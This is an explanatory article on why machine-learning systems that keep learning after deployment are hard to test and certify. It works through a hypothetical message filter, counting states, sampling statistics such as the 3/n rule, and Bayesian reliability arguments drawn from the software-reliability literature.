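# Testing machine-learning systems that keep learning after deployment

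## What is a system that keeps learning after deployment?

Most machine-learning systems do all their learning before anyone uses them. An adaptive system keeps learning after deployment from the messages, corrections or sensor readings it receives, so it may behave differently next month even if no programmer has touched the code. People usually build adaptive systems because they want this change, but it also makes the systems awkward to test, since a test result describes the system only as it was when tested.

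### Models and training

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, defines a model as the learned artefact that encodes the logic of a decision or prediction. A neural network stores that logic in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them by running examples through the model until it produces useful outputs. An example consists of features, which are measurable properties of the thing in question, and often a label, which is the category or value that counts as the right answer. Deployment is the point at which the model starts working on real inputs.

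Most models' parameters stop changing after training. Such a model is called frozen, or often "locked" by regulators. It will return the same output for the same input next year or, if it picks its words partly at random as chatbots do, the same spread of outputs. Ordinary programs also get updates, but new data does not typically alter their core behaviour, as Zhang and colleagues point out, whereas it can alter that of a learning program.

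### Two rules

Two lines are enough to describe an adaptive system:

output = *f*(version, input)

next version = *U*(version, new data)

A version is the system as it stands between two updates, with its parameters and memory fixed. The function *f* takes a version and an input and produces an output. The learning procedure *U* takes the version and any new data and produces the version that will handle the next input. A frozen model with no memory has *f* but no *U*.

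Apply the second rule over and over, to batches of data *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and the version after *n* updates is

version *n* = *U*( … *U*(*U*(version 0, *d*₁), *d*₂) … , *dₙ*)

The system running now depends on its starting state and its history, which is the ordered sequence of inputs and feedback it has learned from since. Two identical copies of a product can become different systems within a week of going to different customers.

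*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (July 2026) studies a system of this kind by training a language model on 20 facts, one at a time. Training on fact *i* changes the parameters from θ*ᵢ*₋₁ to θ*ᵢ*. The model must then answer questions without seeing the fact again, so anything it has learned must be in the weights. For comparison, the original model, with parameters θ₀, receives the fact in its prompt (the text given to the model as input). This changes only the input, so the fact has no effect once it is removed from the prompt. Training changes the weights themselves, so its effect remains without the prompt, and the next update starts from weights that earlier updates have already altered. The experiment tests whether the early facts survive these later updates.

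### A message filter

A much smaller system works the same way. A hypothetical filter screens incoming messages for a group of users. It answers 20 yes/no questions about each message, such as whether it contains a link, whether the sender is missing from the recipient's contacts, and whether it asks for a payment. These answers are the features, and the filter uses only them to choose between two outputs, "block" and "allow". It learns when users correct it, either by releasing a message it wrongly blocked or by reporting one it should have blocked.

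The filter could store what it has learned in many forms. A simple one is a table that gives each feature a number of points. The filter adds up the points for the features present in a message and blocks the message if the total reaches 3. Suppose a link is worth 2 points, an unknown sender 1 and a request for payment 1. A message with a link from an unknown sender scores 3, so the filter blocks it. The recipient, who was expecting the message, releases it. If the learning procedure takes one point off each feature present in a wrongly blocked message, a link is now worth 1 and an unknown sender 0. The same message would then score 1 and get through.

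A different message, from a known contact, contains a link and a request for payment. It scored 3 ("block") before the correction and scores 2 ("allow") afterwards, even though nobody gave the filter any information about it. A tester who had checked the message the day before and recorded that the filter blocks it would have a result for a version that no longer exists.

### Three kinds of learning, and which are in use

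The filter could learn from corrections in several ways. It could change its points after every correction, as above. It could save the week's corrections, retrain on Sunday night and start Monday with a new table. Or it could never change the points and instead keep a list of past mistakes, which it checks before adding up the points. With the list, the model is frozen but the system is still adaptive, because the stored memory is part of the version and the memory grows. A product's behaviour can therefore change even when its weights are frozen, though people tend to assume otherwise.

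When a chatbot uses a remark from ten minutes earlier in the same conversation, its input is longer but its version is unchanged, and nothing persists after the conversation ends. But if a model's context, the text it can take in at once, lasts for six months, that context counts as stored memory for a tester's purposes. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* described a view among AI developers that weight updates from deployment may prove unnecessary, because a model might hold six months of work experience in its context.

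Most large language models still ship with frozen weights. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described deployed models as "largely static", with a fixed knowledge cutoff. The following month's releases fit that description. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup drawn from the vendors' pages, lists each new flagship under a fixed model identifier and gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, a knowledge cutoff of June. This is what one would expect if the vendors freeze the weights, though it does not prove that the weights never change.

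Many people already use systems that store memories while their weights stay frozen. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when Claude seems to remember a user, it retrieves chat information from a separate database, and its weights have not changed. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) report in *Learning on the Job* that storing lessons after each task also raised an agent's success rate on simulated banking work, although they work for the company that makes the memory system.

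Periodic retraining on deployment data is also in commercial use, though less widely. The coding-tool company Cursor turns users' reactions into training signals for its Composer model and can release a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). Outside language models, the machine-vision firm MVTec has added a continual-learning feature meant to let its software adapt to changing production environments. The source is a product notice, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026), which is evidence that the feature exists but not that it works well.

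Some systems update their weights while they run. NASA engineers had a flight controller with a network that did this by 2002, but for large language models the method is still research. *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, a March 2026 article in The Decoder, describes a Princeton framework that scores each answer by what the user does next. Asking the same question again, for example, counts as a bad sign. The framework updates the weights while the model continues to serve requests. Google's more cautious Titans design freezes the main model and updates only the weights of a small memory module beside it when the input is surprising.

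*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors, reports that a model edited its own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model had 27 billion weights and was given access to them and to a set of graded practice problems, but no training tools. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The newspaper found no independent replication, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Each session also started again from the original weights, so the experimenters never applied *U* to its own result, and the model falls some way short of a system that keeps learning.

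Developers have held back for several reasons. Tablan and colleagues note that updating a model's weights requires training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety checks every time. It also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) taught a model a series of tasks and found that after five later updates it retained only 19.3% of what it had learned on the first. Mixing some of the old material into each new round raised this to 84.8%. Another concern, according to Transformer, is that hostile users could easily train a chatbot to be racist if it updated itself on every piece of user feedback.

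Liu and colleagues argue that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is lost certification, ahead of computing time. Benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals of a released model each refer to one exact file. Their method confines new knowledge to the rounding gaps between the values that a compressed file can store, so the original file can be recovered bit for bit. They rightly do not claim that the original's test results carry over to the updated model, because the updated model computes a different function. Being able to restore the tested version is valuable, but it doesn't show how the updated model behaves.

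A column in Mint concludes that when a model never stops changing, an evaluation before release shows only what it could do on the day of the test. Its example is a 2025 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which a one-billion-parameter model at first solved none of the puzzles in a test set, then solved over 70% of them after writing its own training notes and learning from them.

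### The four parts

The two rules leave out data interpretation, which a tester needs to see. Users send and receive messages, press buttons, or do nothing. Data interpretation is the set of steps that turns these raw inputs and feedback into the features, labels or rewards used for learning. In the filter, it includes the code that determines whether a message "asks for a payment" and the decision to treat "allow" as the correct label for a released message.

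The learning procedure then takes the current version and the interpreted data and computes a candidate. In a careful system the candidate does not go straight into service. An update gate, meaning the tests and decision rule that a new version must pass before it replaces the current one, stands in between. With these parts written out, the second rule becomes:

candidate = *U*(current version, interpreted data)

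next version = candidate if the gate accepts it, otherwise the current version

The system therefore has four parts: data interpretation, learning procedure, current version and update gate. The first rule also uses data interpretation, because the filter needs its 20 answers to judge any message. A fault there can therefore corrupt both the current output and the next version. Only the gate is optional. A filter that changes its points after every correction, without a check, in effect has a gate that accepts every update. At the other extreme, Fan, Liu and their co-authors want a person to approve every model that has edited itself.

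### Testing, verification and validation

Zhang and colleagues define testing as any activity designed to reveal bugs, and a bug as any imperfection that makes the system's actual condition differ from the required one. They keep the definition broad because the fault may lie in the data, the learning code or the finished model. They separate offline testing, which uses historical data before release, from online testing, which is done while the system is in use.

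To find a difference between actual and required behaviour, a tester has to know what behaviour was required. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. An oracle is trivial for a program that sorts a list, but for many learning systems it is the hardest thing to obtain, because people build them to answer questions that nobody has answered yet. The filter falls between these two cases. The recipient of a message can usually say whether it was welcome, but somebody has to ask, and asking about every message would defeat the filter's purpose.

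Engineers divide checking a system into verification and validation. NASA's *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) summarizes verification as building the product right and validation as building the right product. The headings of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) make much the same distinction, linking validation to defining the system's purpose and verification to whether the system works as specified. Verifying the filter would include checking that a wrongful block takes one point off each feature present and no others. Validating it would mean asking whether users are better off with a filter that responds to corrections in this way, which they may not be even if the filter passes verification.

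"Verification" and "validation" are also used in other senses. Some researchers use "verification" only for mathematical proof. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, for example, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) associate testing with empirical evidence and verification with formal guarantees. NASA's broader sense of verification includes both tests and proofs, so "formal proof" is a clearer name for the narrow sense. Machine-learning practitioners use "validation data" to mean the examples on which they tune a learning algorithm's settings, which has little to do with checking whether a product is needed.

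Older verification practice relied heavily on frozen models. For example, NASA's list of verification checks includes one for networks that finish learning before flight, in which Mackall and colleagues would have engineers confirm that loading the trained weights into the system has not altered them. An adaptive system's weights change during normal operation, so engineers would need a harder check that the weights have changed only in ways the learning procedure permits.

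Even a frozen model's test results can go out of date through distribution shift, which is a change between testing and use in the kinds of input or in how inputs relate to correct answers. The filter's inputs would change in December, when parcel notices with links from unknown senders suddenly make up much of the traffic. Their relation to correct answers would change if a local bank began to send genuine payment requests by message, because features that used to indicate fraud would then often indicate a bill. Learning from corrections is meant to keep the filter accurate through such changes, but it does this by replacing the version that the tester examined. An old test result can therefore mislead because the messages have changed, because the filter has changed, or both.

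## Why can't every behaviour be tested?

A tester who wanted certainty could try every possible input and check every output. This is easy for the message filter as long as the filter is frozen. Its 20 yes/no questions have 2²⁰ possible sets of answers, a little over a million, and testing them all at 1,000 per second takes about 17.5 minutes. The number is this small only because the filter reduces each message to 20 answers. If it read the text itself, a tester would have to try 26²⁰ inputs, about 2 × 10²⁸, to cover just the messages made of 20 lower-case letters.

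If the filter learns from its users, and they can confirm a decision as well as correct it, any input can come with either label, "block" or "allow". This makes 2²¹ possible learning examples. A history is a sequence of these examples, so there are 2²¹⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶³, possible histories of ten examples. Running a single test after each history would take about 5 × 10⁵² years at the same speed, while a filter with a few hundred users might collect ten examples in a single morning.

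Having too many cases to test is an old problem in computing. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, described a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. His lecture *On the reliability of programs* gives 30,000 years for a machine that does 2¹⁴ multiplications a second.

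Before release, a filter needs to work correctly after every possible history, even though it will have only one, because nobody knows which one that will be. Dijkstra made the same argument about his multiplier. It would perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right. The argument is weaker after release, because a tester can then examine the one version that has arisen. For this filter that takes 17.5 minutes, though if the filter learns from every correction, a new version may have replaced the old one before the test ends.

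Stored data makes ordinary software hard to test completely too. The textbook *The Art of Software Testing* gives the example of an airline reservation system, where each booking affects later ones, so a complete test would have to include every possible sequence of transactions. In the filter, the blocking rule changes as well as the stored data.

### Histories and versions

There are fewer versions to test than histories, because different histories can lead to the same version, and the tester needs to test each version only once.

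If the filter that keeps a list stores every labelled example, and the list's order makes no difference, the tester can ignore the order in which the examples arrived. Ten different examples can arrive in 10! (about 3.6 million) orders, so dividing by 10! reduces the 1.6 × 10⁶³ histories to roughly 4.5 × 10⁵⁶ versions. The result is approximate because a history that repeats an example has fewer distinct orders.

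When the filter adjusts its points instead, order can matter. Suppose the filter starts with the original points (2 for a link, 1 each for an unknown sender and a request for payment, with blocking at 3) and also gives 2 for text in capitals. Two messages that the user wants are about to arrive. Both have a link, and one comes from an unknown sender while the other asks for a payment. Each would score 3.

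- If the message from the unknown sender arrives first, its release lowers a link to 1 point and an unknown sender to 0, as before. The payment request then scores 2 and gets through, so nothing else changes.
- If the payment request arrives first, a link falls to 1 and a request for payment to 0. The message from the unknown sender then scores 2 and gets through.

The same two messages have produced two different tables. A later message in capitals that asks for a payment scores 3 under one table and 2 under the other, so one filter blocks it and the other allows it.

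Even so, the points filter has far fewer versions than the list. Suppose a report adds a point to each feature present, a release subtracts a point from each, and a confirmation changes nothing. Ten examples can then move a feature's points by at most ten in either direction, so each of the 20 features has at most 21 possible values. That allows at most 21²⁰ tables, or about 2.8 × 10²⁶. Vast numbers of histories must end in the same table, but there are still far too many tables to test.

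Finally, suppose the designers fix the points permanently, so that learning can change only the blocking threshold, the total at which the filter blocks a message, and can set it to one of 100 values. The filter then has at most 100 versions, however long its history. Running every input through every version takes about 105 million tests, or 29 hours. Checking every possible update means applying each of the 2²¹ possible examples to each of the 100 versions, which takes about 58 hours.

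| What learning may change | Versions after ten examples | Time to run every input through every version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 17.5 minutes |
| The blocking threshold | at most 100 | at most 29 hours |
| The points for 20 features | at most 2.8 × 10²⁶ | at most 9 × 10²¹ years |
| A list of stored examples | about 4.5 × 10⁵⁶ | about 1.5 × 10⁵² years |

Whether testers can test an adaptive system completely therefore depends on how much it may learn. A filter that can adjust only its threshold can only become stricter or more lenient. When a recipient releases a parcel notice, the filter can respond only by letting more of everything through, including fraud. Designers who want it to tell parcel notices from fraud must let it learn more, and testers can then no longer test it completely in 29 hours.

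### When single updates are enough

The 58-hour check also covers histories of more than one example, because a longer history is a series of single updates. If every update works from every version, any series of updates works too.

The theory of finite state machines shows when this reasoning is safe. A finite state machine has a limited number of states, and its current state and input together determine its output and next state. The threshold filter is such a machine, and each of its versions is a state. In *Conformance Testing*, Lee and Yannakakis consider a tester who has the design of a machine and wants to know whether a sealed box follows it. If the box reliably reports its state on request, the tester only has to trigger every transition and check the resulting output and state. For the filter, this means reading the threshold after every update.

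If the tester can reliably reset the machine but cannot read its state, Lee and Yannakakis give a method in which the number of steps grows in proportion to *pn*³, where *p* is the number of possible inputs and *n* the number of states. The filter has 100 states and about 3 million inputs, counting both messages to judge and examples to learn from, so *pn*³ is about 3 × 10¹². That many steps would take about a century at 1,000 a second. The filter should need far fewer than this worst case, since a few well-chosen messages show where its threshold lies. Still, the worst case is a good reason to build adaptive systems whose current version a tester can read directly.

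The tester also needs an upper limit on the number of states. Without one, as Lee and Yannakakis explain, no test is long enough, because the fault may lie in a part of the machine that the test never reaches. Suppose the filter contains a forgotten counter that switches it to a different rule after 10,000 corrections. The filter has far more than the 100 states its designers counted, and a check that loads each threshold with the counter at zero will miss the fault. If a system's memory can grow for ever, its number of states has no upper limit.

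They also assume that the machine does not change during the test. Learning does not violate this assumption, because an update only moves the machine from one state to another, but a programmer who patches the learning procedure creates a new machine. Randomness in the learning procedure also makes testing harder. Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues point out in *Testing machine learning based systems* (2020) that repeated training on the same data may produce different behaviour, so running an update once shows only one of the versions it might produce.

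Two versions that give the same outputs now may give different outputs after the same correction, so testers can't always save work by treating them as one. Suppose a feature is worth 3 points in one version of the points filter and 5 in another. Both block a message that has only that feature. After a recipient releases such a message, the feature is worth 2 points in the first version and 4 in the second, so the first now allows the message while the second still blocks it. Lee and Yannakakis count two states as equivalent only if they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs, which here includes every sequence of corrections.

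### Grouping inputs into classes

Testers of ordinary software rarely test every input. They divide the inputs into equivalence classes, groups they expect the program to treat alike, and test one or a few members of each. If a form accepts between 1 and 999 items, *The Art of Software Testing* recommends one class for valid numbers, one for numbers that are too small and one for numbers that are too large. It also recommends tests at the edges of each class, where experience shows errors are more likely.

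The textbook describes the assumption behind this as reasonable but not certain. For example, a program that classifies triangles might contain a special check that wrongly labels a triangle with sides 3842, 3842 and 3842 as scalene. Testing other equilateral triangles would not reveal the error. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if the program either succeeds on all its members or fails on all of them. One test per class is enough only if every class is homogeneous. They argue that showing this in general amounts to proving the program correct, which would make the tests largely unnecessary. They still consider such classes essential when looking for particular faults, especially rare and catastrophic ones.

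Grouping works very well for the frozen filter. If only the four features above carry points and the other 16 carry none, the million inputs fall into 16 classes of 65,536, and every message in a class has the same score. Sixteen tests can then stand in for a million, provided the tester has read the table and trusts the code that adds up the points. Dijkstra recommended this kind of shortcut, which uses knowledge of a mechanism's internal structure to reduce the number of tests.

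A single correction can make these classes invalid. Suppose the released message from the unknown sender also contained a picture, a feature worth 0 until then. Releasing the message also lowers the value of a picture to −1. Before the correction, messages in capitals with a link, from a known contact and with no payment request, formed one class that scored 4. Now those without a picture score 3 and are blocked, while those with a picture score 2 and are allowed. A tester who kept the old classes might try one message without a picture and wrongly conclude that the filter blocks the whole class.

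An update can also move the boundary between two classes. While the filter's threshold is 3, tests with totals of 2 and 3 check the boundary. If learning raises the threshold to 5, both messages get through, and no test checks the new boundary between 4 and 5. The filter with a list is even harder to test, because every stored message is a special case like the 3842 triangle, and users add these after the tester has finished.

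Some groupings, however, remain valid as the system learns. In the threshold filter, messages with the same total always receive the same decision, whatever the threshold. If the totals run from 0 to 99, the tester needs only one message for each total. Testing 100 messages on each of 100 versions requires 10,000 tests, which take ten seconds, compared with 29 hours for the full check. This again depends on the tester knowing that the filter only adds up fixed points.

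It is hard to know how much of a neural network's behaviour a test set has covered. In ordinary software, testers often measure how much of the code their tests have run. Riccio and colleagues explain that this measure is almost useless for a learned component, because the decision logic is in the weights and the code is usually a plain sequence of library calls that a single input can run in full. Researchers have instead tried counting how many of the network's units a test set activates, but Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) report in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* that a test set can activate every unit and still miss wrong outputs.

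### Knowing the right answer

These times cover only running the filter. The tester also needs a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether each output is correct. Dijkstra's multiplier is easy to check because anyone can work out a product by another method, but a person who took ten seconds to judge each of the filter's million or so inputs would need about 2,900 hours. Some inputs also have no single correct output, because a genuine parcel notice and a fraudulent one can produce the same 20 answers.

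Learned components also lack a complete specification to judge outputs against, as *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) notes. The filter is still deterministic. It contains no randomness, so the same history always produces the same version, and its answers change because it learns. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) is therefore too sweeping when it says that machine learning violates two assumptions of traditional testing, deterministic behaviour and well-defined oracles. Marijan and Gotlieb attribute changes in a learning system's outputs to non-determinism, which does not explain the changes in the filter's answers.

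Learning also makes answer keys go out of date, as the literature review *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025) notes. Suppose a tester's key has "block" for a certain kind of advertisement, but users release three of them and the filter starts to allow such messages. This is a failure by the old key, but it may be what the users wanted. The tester has to decide what the filter should have learned from those three releases. The right output may therefore depend on the history as well as the message, and a complete answer key would have to cover all the histories too.

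One partial substitute for an oracle is a pseudo-oracle, where testers build several systems to the same specification, give them the same inputs and investigate any disagreements. Marijan and Gotlieb warn that this is expensive and that separate implementations can share the same error. Testers must also give adaptive systems the same history, or the systems may disagree for legitimate reasons. Another partial substitute is a metamorphic relation, which testers use to check two related runs against each other. Riccio and colleagues observe that with no oracle at all, tests can detect only crashes.

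### What a finite set of tests still shows

Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. This holds when there are too many cases to try and the tester knows nothing about the inside of the program. The frozen filter is an exception because a tester with a complete and correct answer key could check all million of its inputs in 17.5 minutes and establish whether it makes any mistakes on them.

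Tests usually cover only some inputs and some versions. A failed test still proves that the tested version has a fault, if the test judges the output correctly. A passed test shows what that version does with that input. To repeat the test later, testers need a record of which version they tested, so *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends careful configuration control for systems that keep learning, along with periodic re-testing.

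A failed test stays informative for longer than a passed one. Suppose ten legitimate corrections lead the filter to block every message from a hospital. An eleventh correction may fix this, but the tester now knows that the learning procedure can produce such a version, and can replay the corrections to find out why. A pass gives no comparable information about the next version. Even for the current version, estimating how often untested inputs would fail requires statistics and assumptions about how the tested inputs were chosen.

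## What does a clean test record prove, and for how long?

Suppose a tester freezes the message filter, draws 3,000 messages at random from its real traffic and asks each recipient whether the filter decided correctly. At ten seconds a message, this takes a little over eight hours, while judging every possible input would take 2,900. If the filter makes no mistakes on the sample, it may still fail on other messages, but it is unlikely to fail often, and the tester can calculate a likely upper limit on its failure rate.

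### The 3/*n* rule

If the filter fails on a randomly drawn message with probability *p*, it gets one message right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* messages in a row with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* if the tests are independent. When *p* is 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean tests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%, and a larger *p* makes it smaller. After 3,000 clean tests, a tester who accepts a 5% risk that a filter with such a failure rate would pass them all can therefore rule out failure rates of 0.1% and above.

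To get the general rule, set (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. At 95% confidence, *n* clean tests support the claim that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. At 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same figures for software that responds to separate demands: 3,000 clean demands for a rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, and 4,600 at 99%. Showing that the rate is below a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many clean tests.

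*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the filter has a 95% chance of meeting the bound, although Ladkin and Littlewood describe it in much those terms. If a company's filters all failed on 0.2% of messages, about one in 400 would pass 3,000 tests by luck, and every filter that passed would have a failure rate twice the bound.

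### What has to be true of the tests

The tester must draw test messages from the same distribution as the messages in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be identical, not just "very similar". Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode in which it stops doing its job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. A long clean record from sites where that combination never occurred does not show how the software will perform at a site where it occasionally does. Tests chosen for their difficulty also fail to meet this condition. They are good for finding faults, but passing 3,000 of them does not show that the failure rate in real use is below 0.1%.

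Even a representative sample gives only an average failure rate. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) argue in *CUBICS* that a single overall failure probability is rarely adequate for learned components, because their performance depends heavily on the situation. For example, a camera system is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather. If 1% of the filter's messages come from hospitals, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 hospital messages. Thirty tests without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate for hospital messages is below about 10%.

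The tester also has to notice every failure. If recipients spot only half of the filter's mistakes, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 messages are 100 newsletters sent to 30 people each, the tester has closer to 100 tests, and the bound is 3%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

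Finally, the failure probability must stay constant and the software must be "effectively stateless", meaning that nothing left over from earlier inputs affects how it handles the next one. An adaptive system fails this condition because it is designed to learn from earlier inputs. If software returns to a known starting state at set times, Ladkin and Littlewood suggest counting everything between two resets as a single test. A filter that learns all week and returns to its factory points every Sunday night would qualify, though it would lose what it had learned that week. The tester would need 3,000 clean weeks to claim that fewer than 0.1% of weeks contain a failure. That would take 57 years with one user's filter. It could take one week with 3,000 users who have separate filters, if their weeks were independent, but a fraud campaign aimed at all of them would break that independence.

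### When the target is one in a billion

Running three thousand tests is practical, but some reliability requirements would take far too long to test. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, which may be required to have at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take an expected 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce the expected time to the first failure to 114 years.

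Even 114 years is optimistic, because Butler and Finelli chose the shortest possible test, which stops at the first failure and leaves a large risk of a wrong conclusion. By the 3/*n* rule, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻¹⁰ per hour takes 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

Testing takes far less time if the system is slow and testers can run it faster than real time. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years becomes 1.32 years. They doubt this helps much in practice, because flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, and somebody or something also has to check each answer.

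All of this assumes a constant chance of failure per input, *p*. In a footnote, Butler and Finelli explain that a changing chance makes the problem harder because the tester has to estimate a whole curve, *p*(*t*), instead of one number. For each point in time that matters, the tester must put the system into a random state it might be in at that time, then give it random inputs. Butler and Finelli argue that if the problem is intractable for a constant *p*, it is unrealistic to expect it to be tractable for a changing one.

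An adaptive system's current version depends on its history, so a tester must sample histories as well as inputs. To estimate a message filter's failure rate on day 30, a tester could run 3,000 copies through different month-long histories and then give each copy one test message. If all pass, the tester can conclude with about 95% confidence that the failure rate on day 30 is below 0.1%. A claim about day 60 needs another month of history for every copy. The histories must also resemble those that real users will produce, which is much harder to arrange before release than a realistic sample of messages.

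The result is also an average over histories. A failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every user's filter fails on one message in 1,000, or that one user in 1,000 has a filter that has learned to fail on every message. Butler and Finelli could pool the hours of 10,000 copies because the copies were identical, but copies that learn from different users soon differ.

Even if learning generally improves a system, its old test record can overstate how good it is now, because the most recent update may have introduced a new fault. Engineers have long relied on a similar expectation of improvement in debugging, plotting the failure rate as it falls with each fix and extending the line. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability had dropped from 98% to under 0.1% per input over six fixes. According to the extended line, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the 10⁻⁹ target,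 and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) raises an objection that applies to easier targets too. The most recent fix may have introduced a new fault, there is no limit to how bad that fault might be, and the earlier trend contains no information about it.

### Counting evidence from before the test

The calculations so far use only the test results. Engineers also know how the system was built, what they have proved about its parts and how similar systems have behaved. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results to get a posterior. But nobody can honestly supply a probability for every possible rate, and when failures are very rare, the probabilities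 the assessor makes up to fill the gaps can determine the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues describe, an assessor might say only "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.01%". Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion and reports that. Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the rate it refers to and *b* for the bound the assessor wants to establish. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the failure rate is at most *b* is no lower than

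θ(1 − ε)*ⁿ* / [θ(1 − ε)*ⁿ* + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)*ⁿ*]

The least favourable prior puts the 80% exactly at 0.01%, the worst rate consistent with the assessor's belief. It puts the other 20% just above *b*, where an unacceptable system has the best chance of passing the tests. With *b* at 0.1%, about 1,730 clean tests raise the probability that the claim is true to 95%. The 3/*n* rule does not give this probability, and it requires about 1,300 more tests. The saving comes entirely from the assessor's initial 80% belief, since an assessor who starts at 50% needs about 3,270 tests, more than the 3/*n* rule requires.

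Salako and Muhammad (2025) show in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a seemingly neutral prior can greatly reduce the number of clean tests required. They want a 99% probability that a program will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities between 0 and 1 as equally likely, 4,602 clean demands are enough. When they keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges and assume the worst within each, they need 46,861, about 42,000 more, because they no longer assume that probability is spread evenly within each range.

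So the method answers Butler and Finelli only where the prior evidence is good. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify, and Salako and Muhammad note that at ultra-high reliability, the partial prior will strongly influence the result. An assessor with a target of 10⁻⁹ therefore has to get most of the confidence from evidence gathered before the test.

After an adaptive system updates, earlier evidence about its learned weights may no longer apply, but evidence about the parts that never learn still does. Zhao and colleagues suggest using this second kind of evidence for self-driving cars. If a car has a simple, fixed safety subsystem that can stop it, the overall failure rate may stay low and roughly constant while the learned parts change. They call this a first approximation, because learning also changes which failures the subsystem has to catch.

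### Modest targets

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues for measuring failure rates wherever the target allows it. In his example, a system fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and the backup 10⁻². Engineers often enter an implausibly low rate for the program, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the main risk. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the program and backup together fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times that of C, and the engineers should work on them first. An estimate within a factor of ten is enough to get this decision right.

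Ashmore calculates that it takes 4.61 million tests without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that a system's failure rate is no higher than one in a million. His test environment ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a 32-core machine could finish in under eight minutes. The test oracle, a formal specification that computed the right answers, took up most of that time, and few learned systems have one. He also concedes that real-time software, whose target is a failure rate per hour, would need 4.61 million hours of testing. Ashmore therefore disagrees with Butler and Finelli less than the titles of their papers suggest.

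A message filter is a good candidate for this approach. A failure rate of 0.1% may well be acceptable, and eight hours of judging is reasonable for a filter that updates once a week. However, repeating the test for many updates creates statistical problems. A filter that updates after every correction changes too quickly to test this way.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

The strict policy is to restart the test record after each update. Littlewood recommends this for safety-critical software, treating the program as new after a fix and counting only the failure-free running since. But restarting discards the failures along with the successes. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. With the uniform prior, a single failure then roughly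 doubles the total number of demands needed, from 4,602 to 9,229. This matters a great deal for a filter that learns from corrections, because each correction is a failure, and a record that restarted at every update would never show one.

The opposite policy is to keep the old record and assume it still applies. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a language model is argued to be safe because two earlier versions ran safely for over a year and the new one matches or beats them on safety benchmarks. The paper cautions that such an inference cannot guarantee future behaviour.

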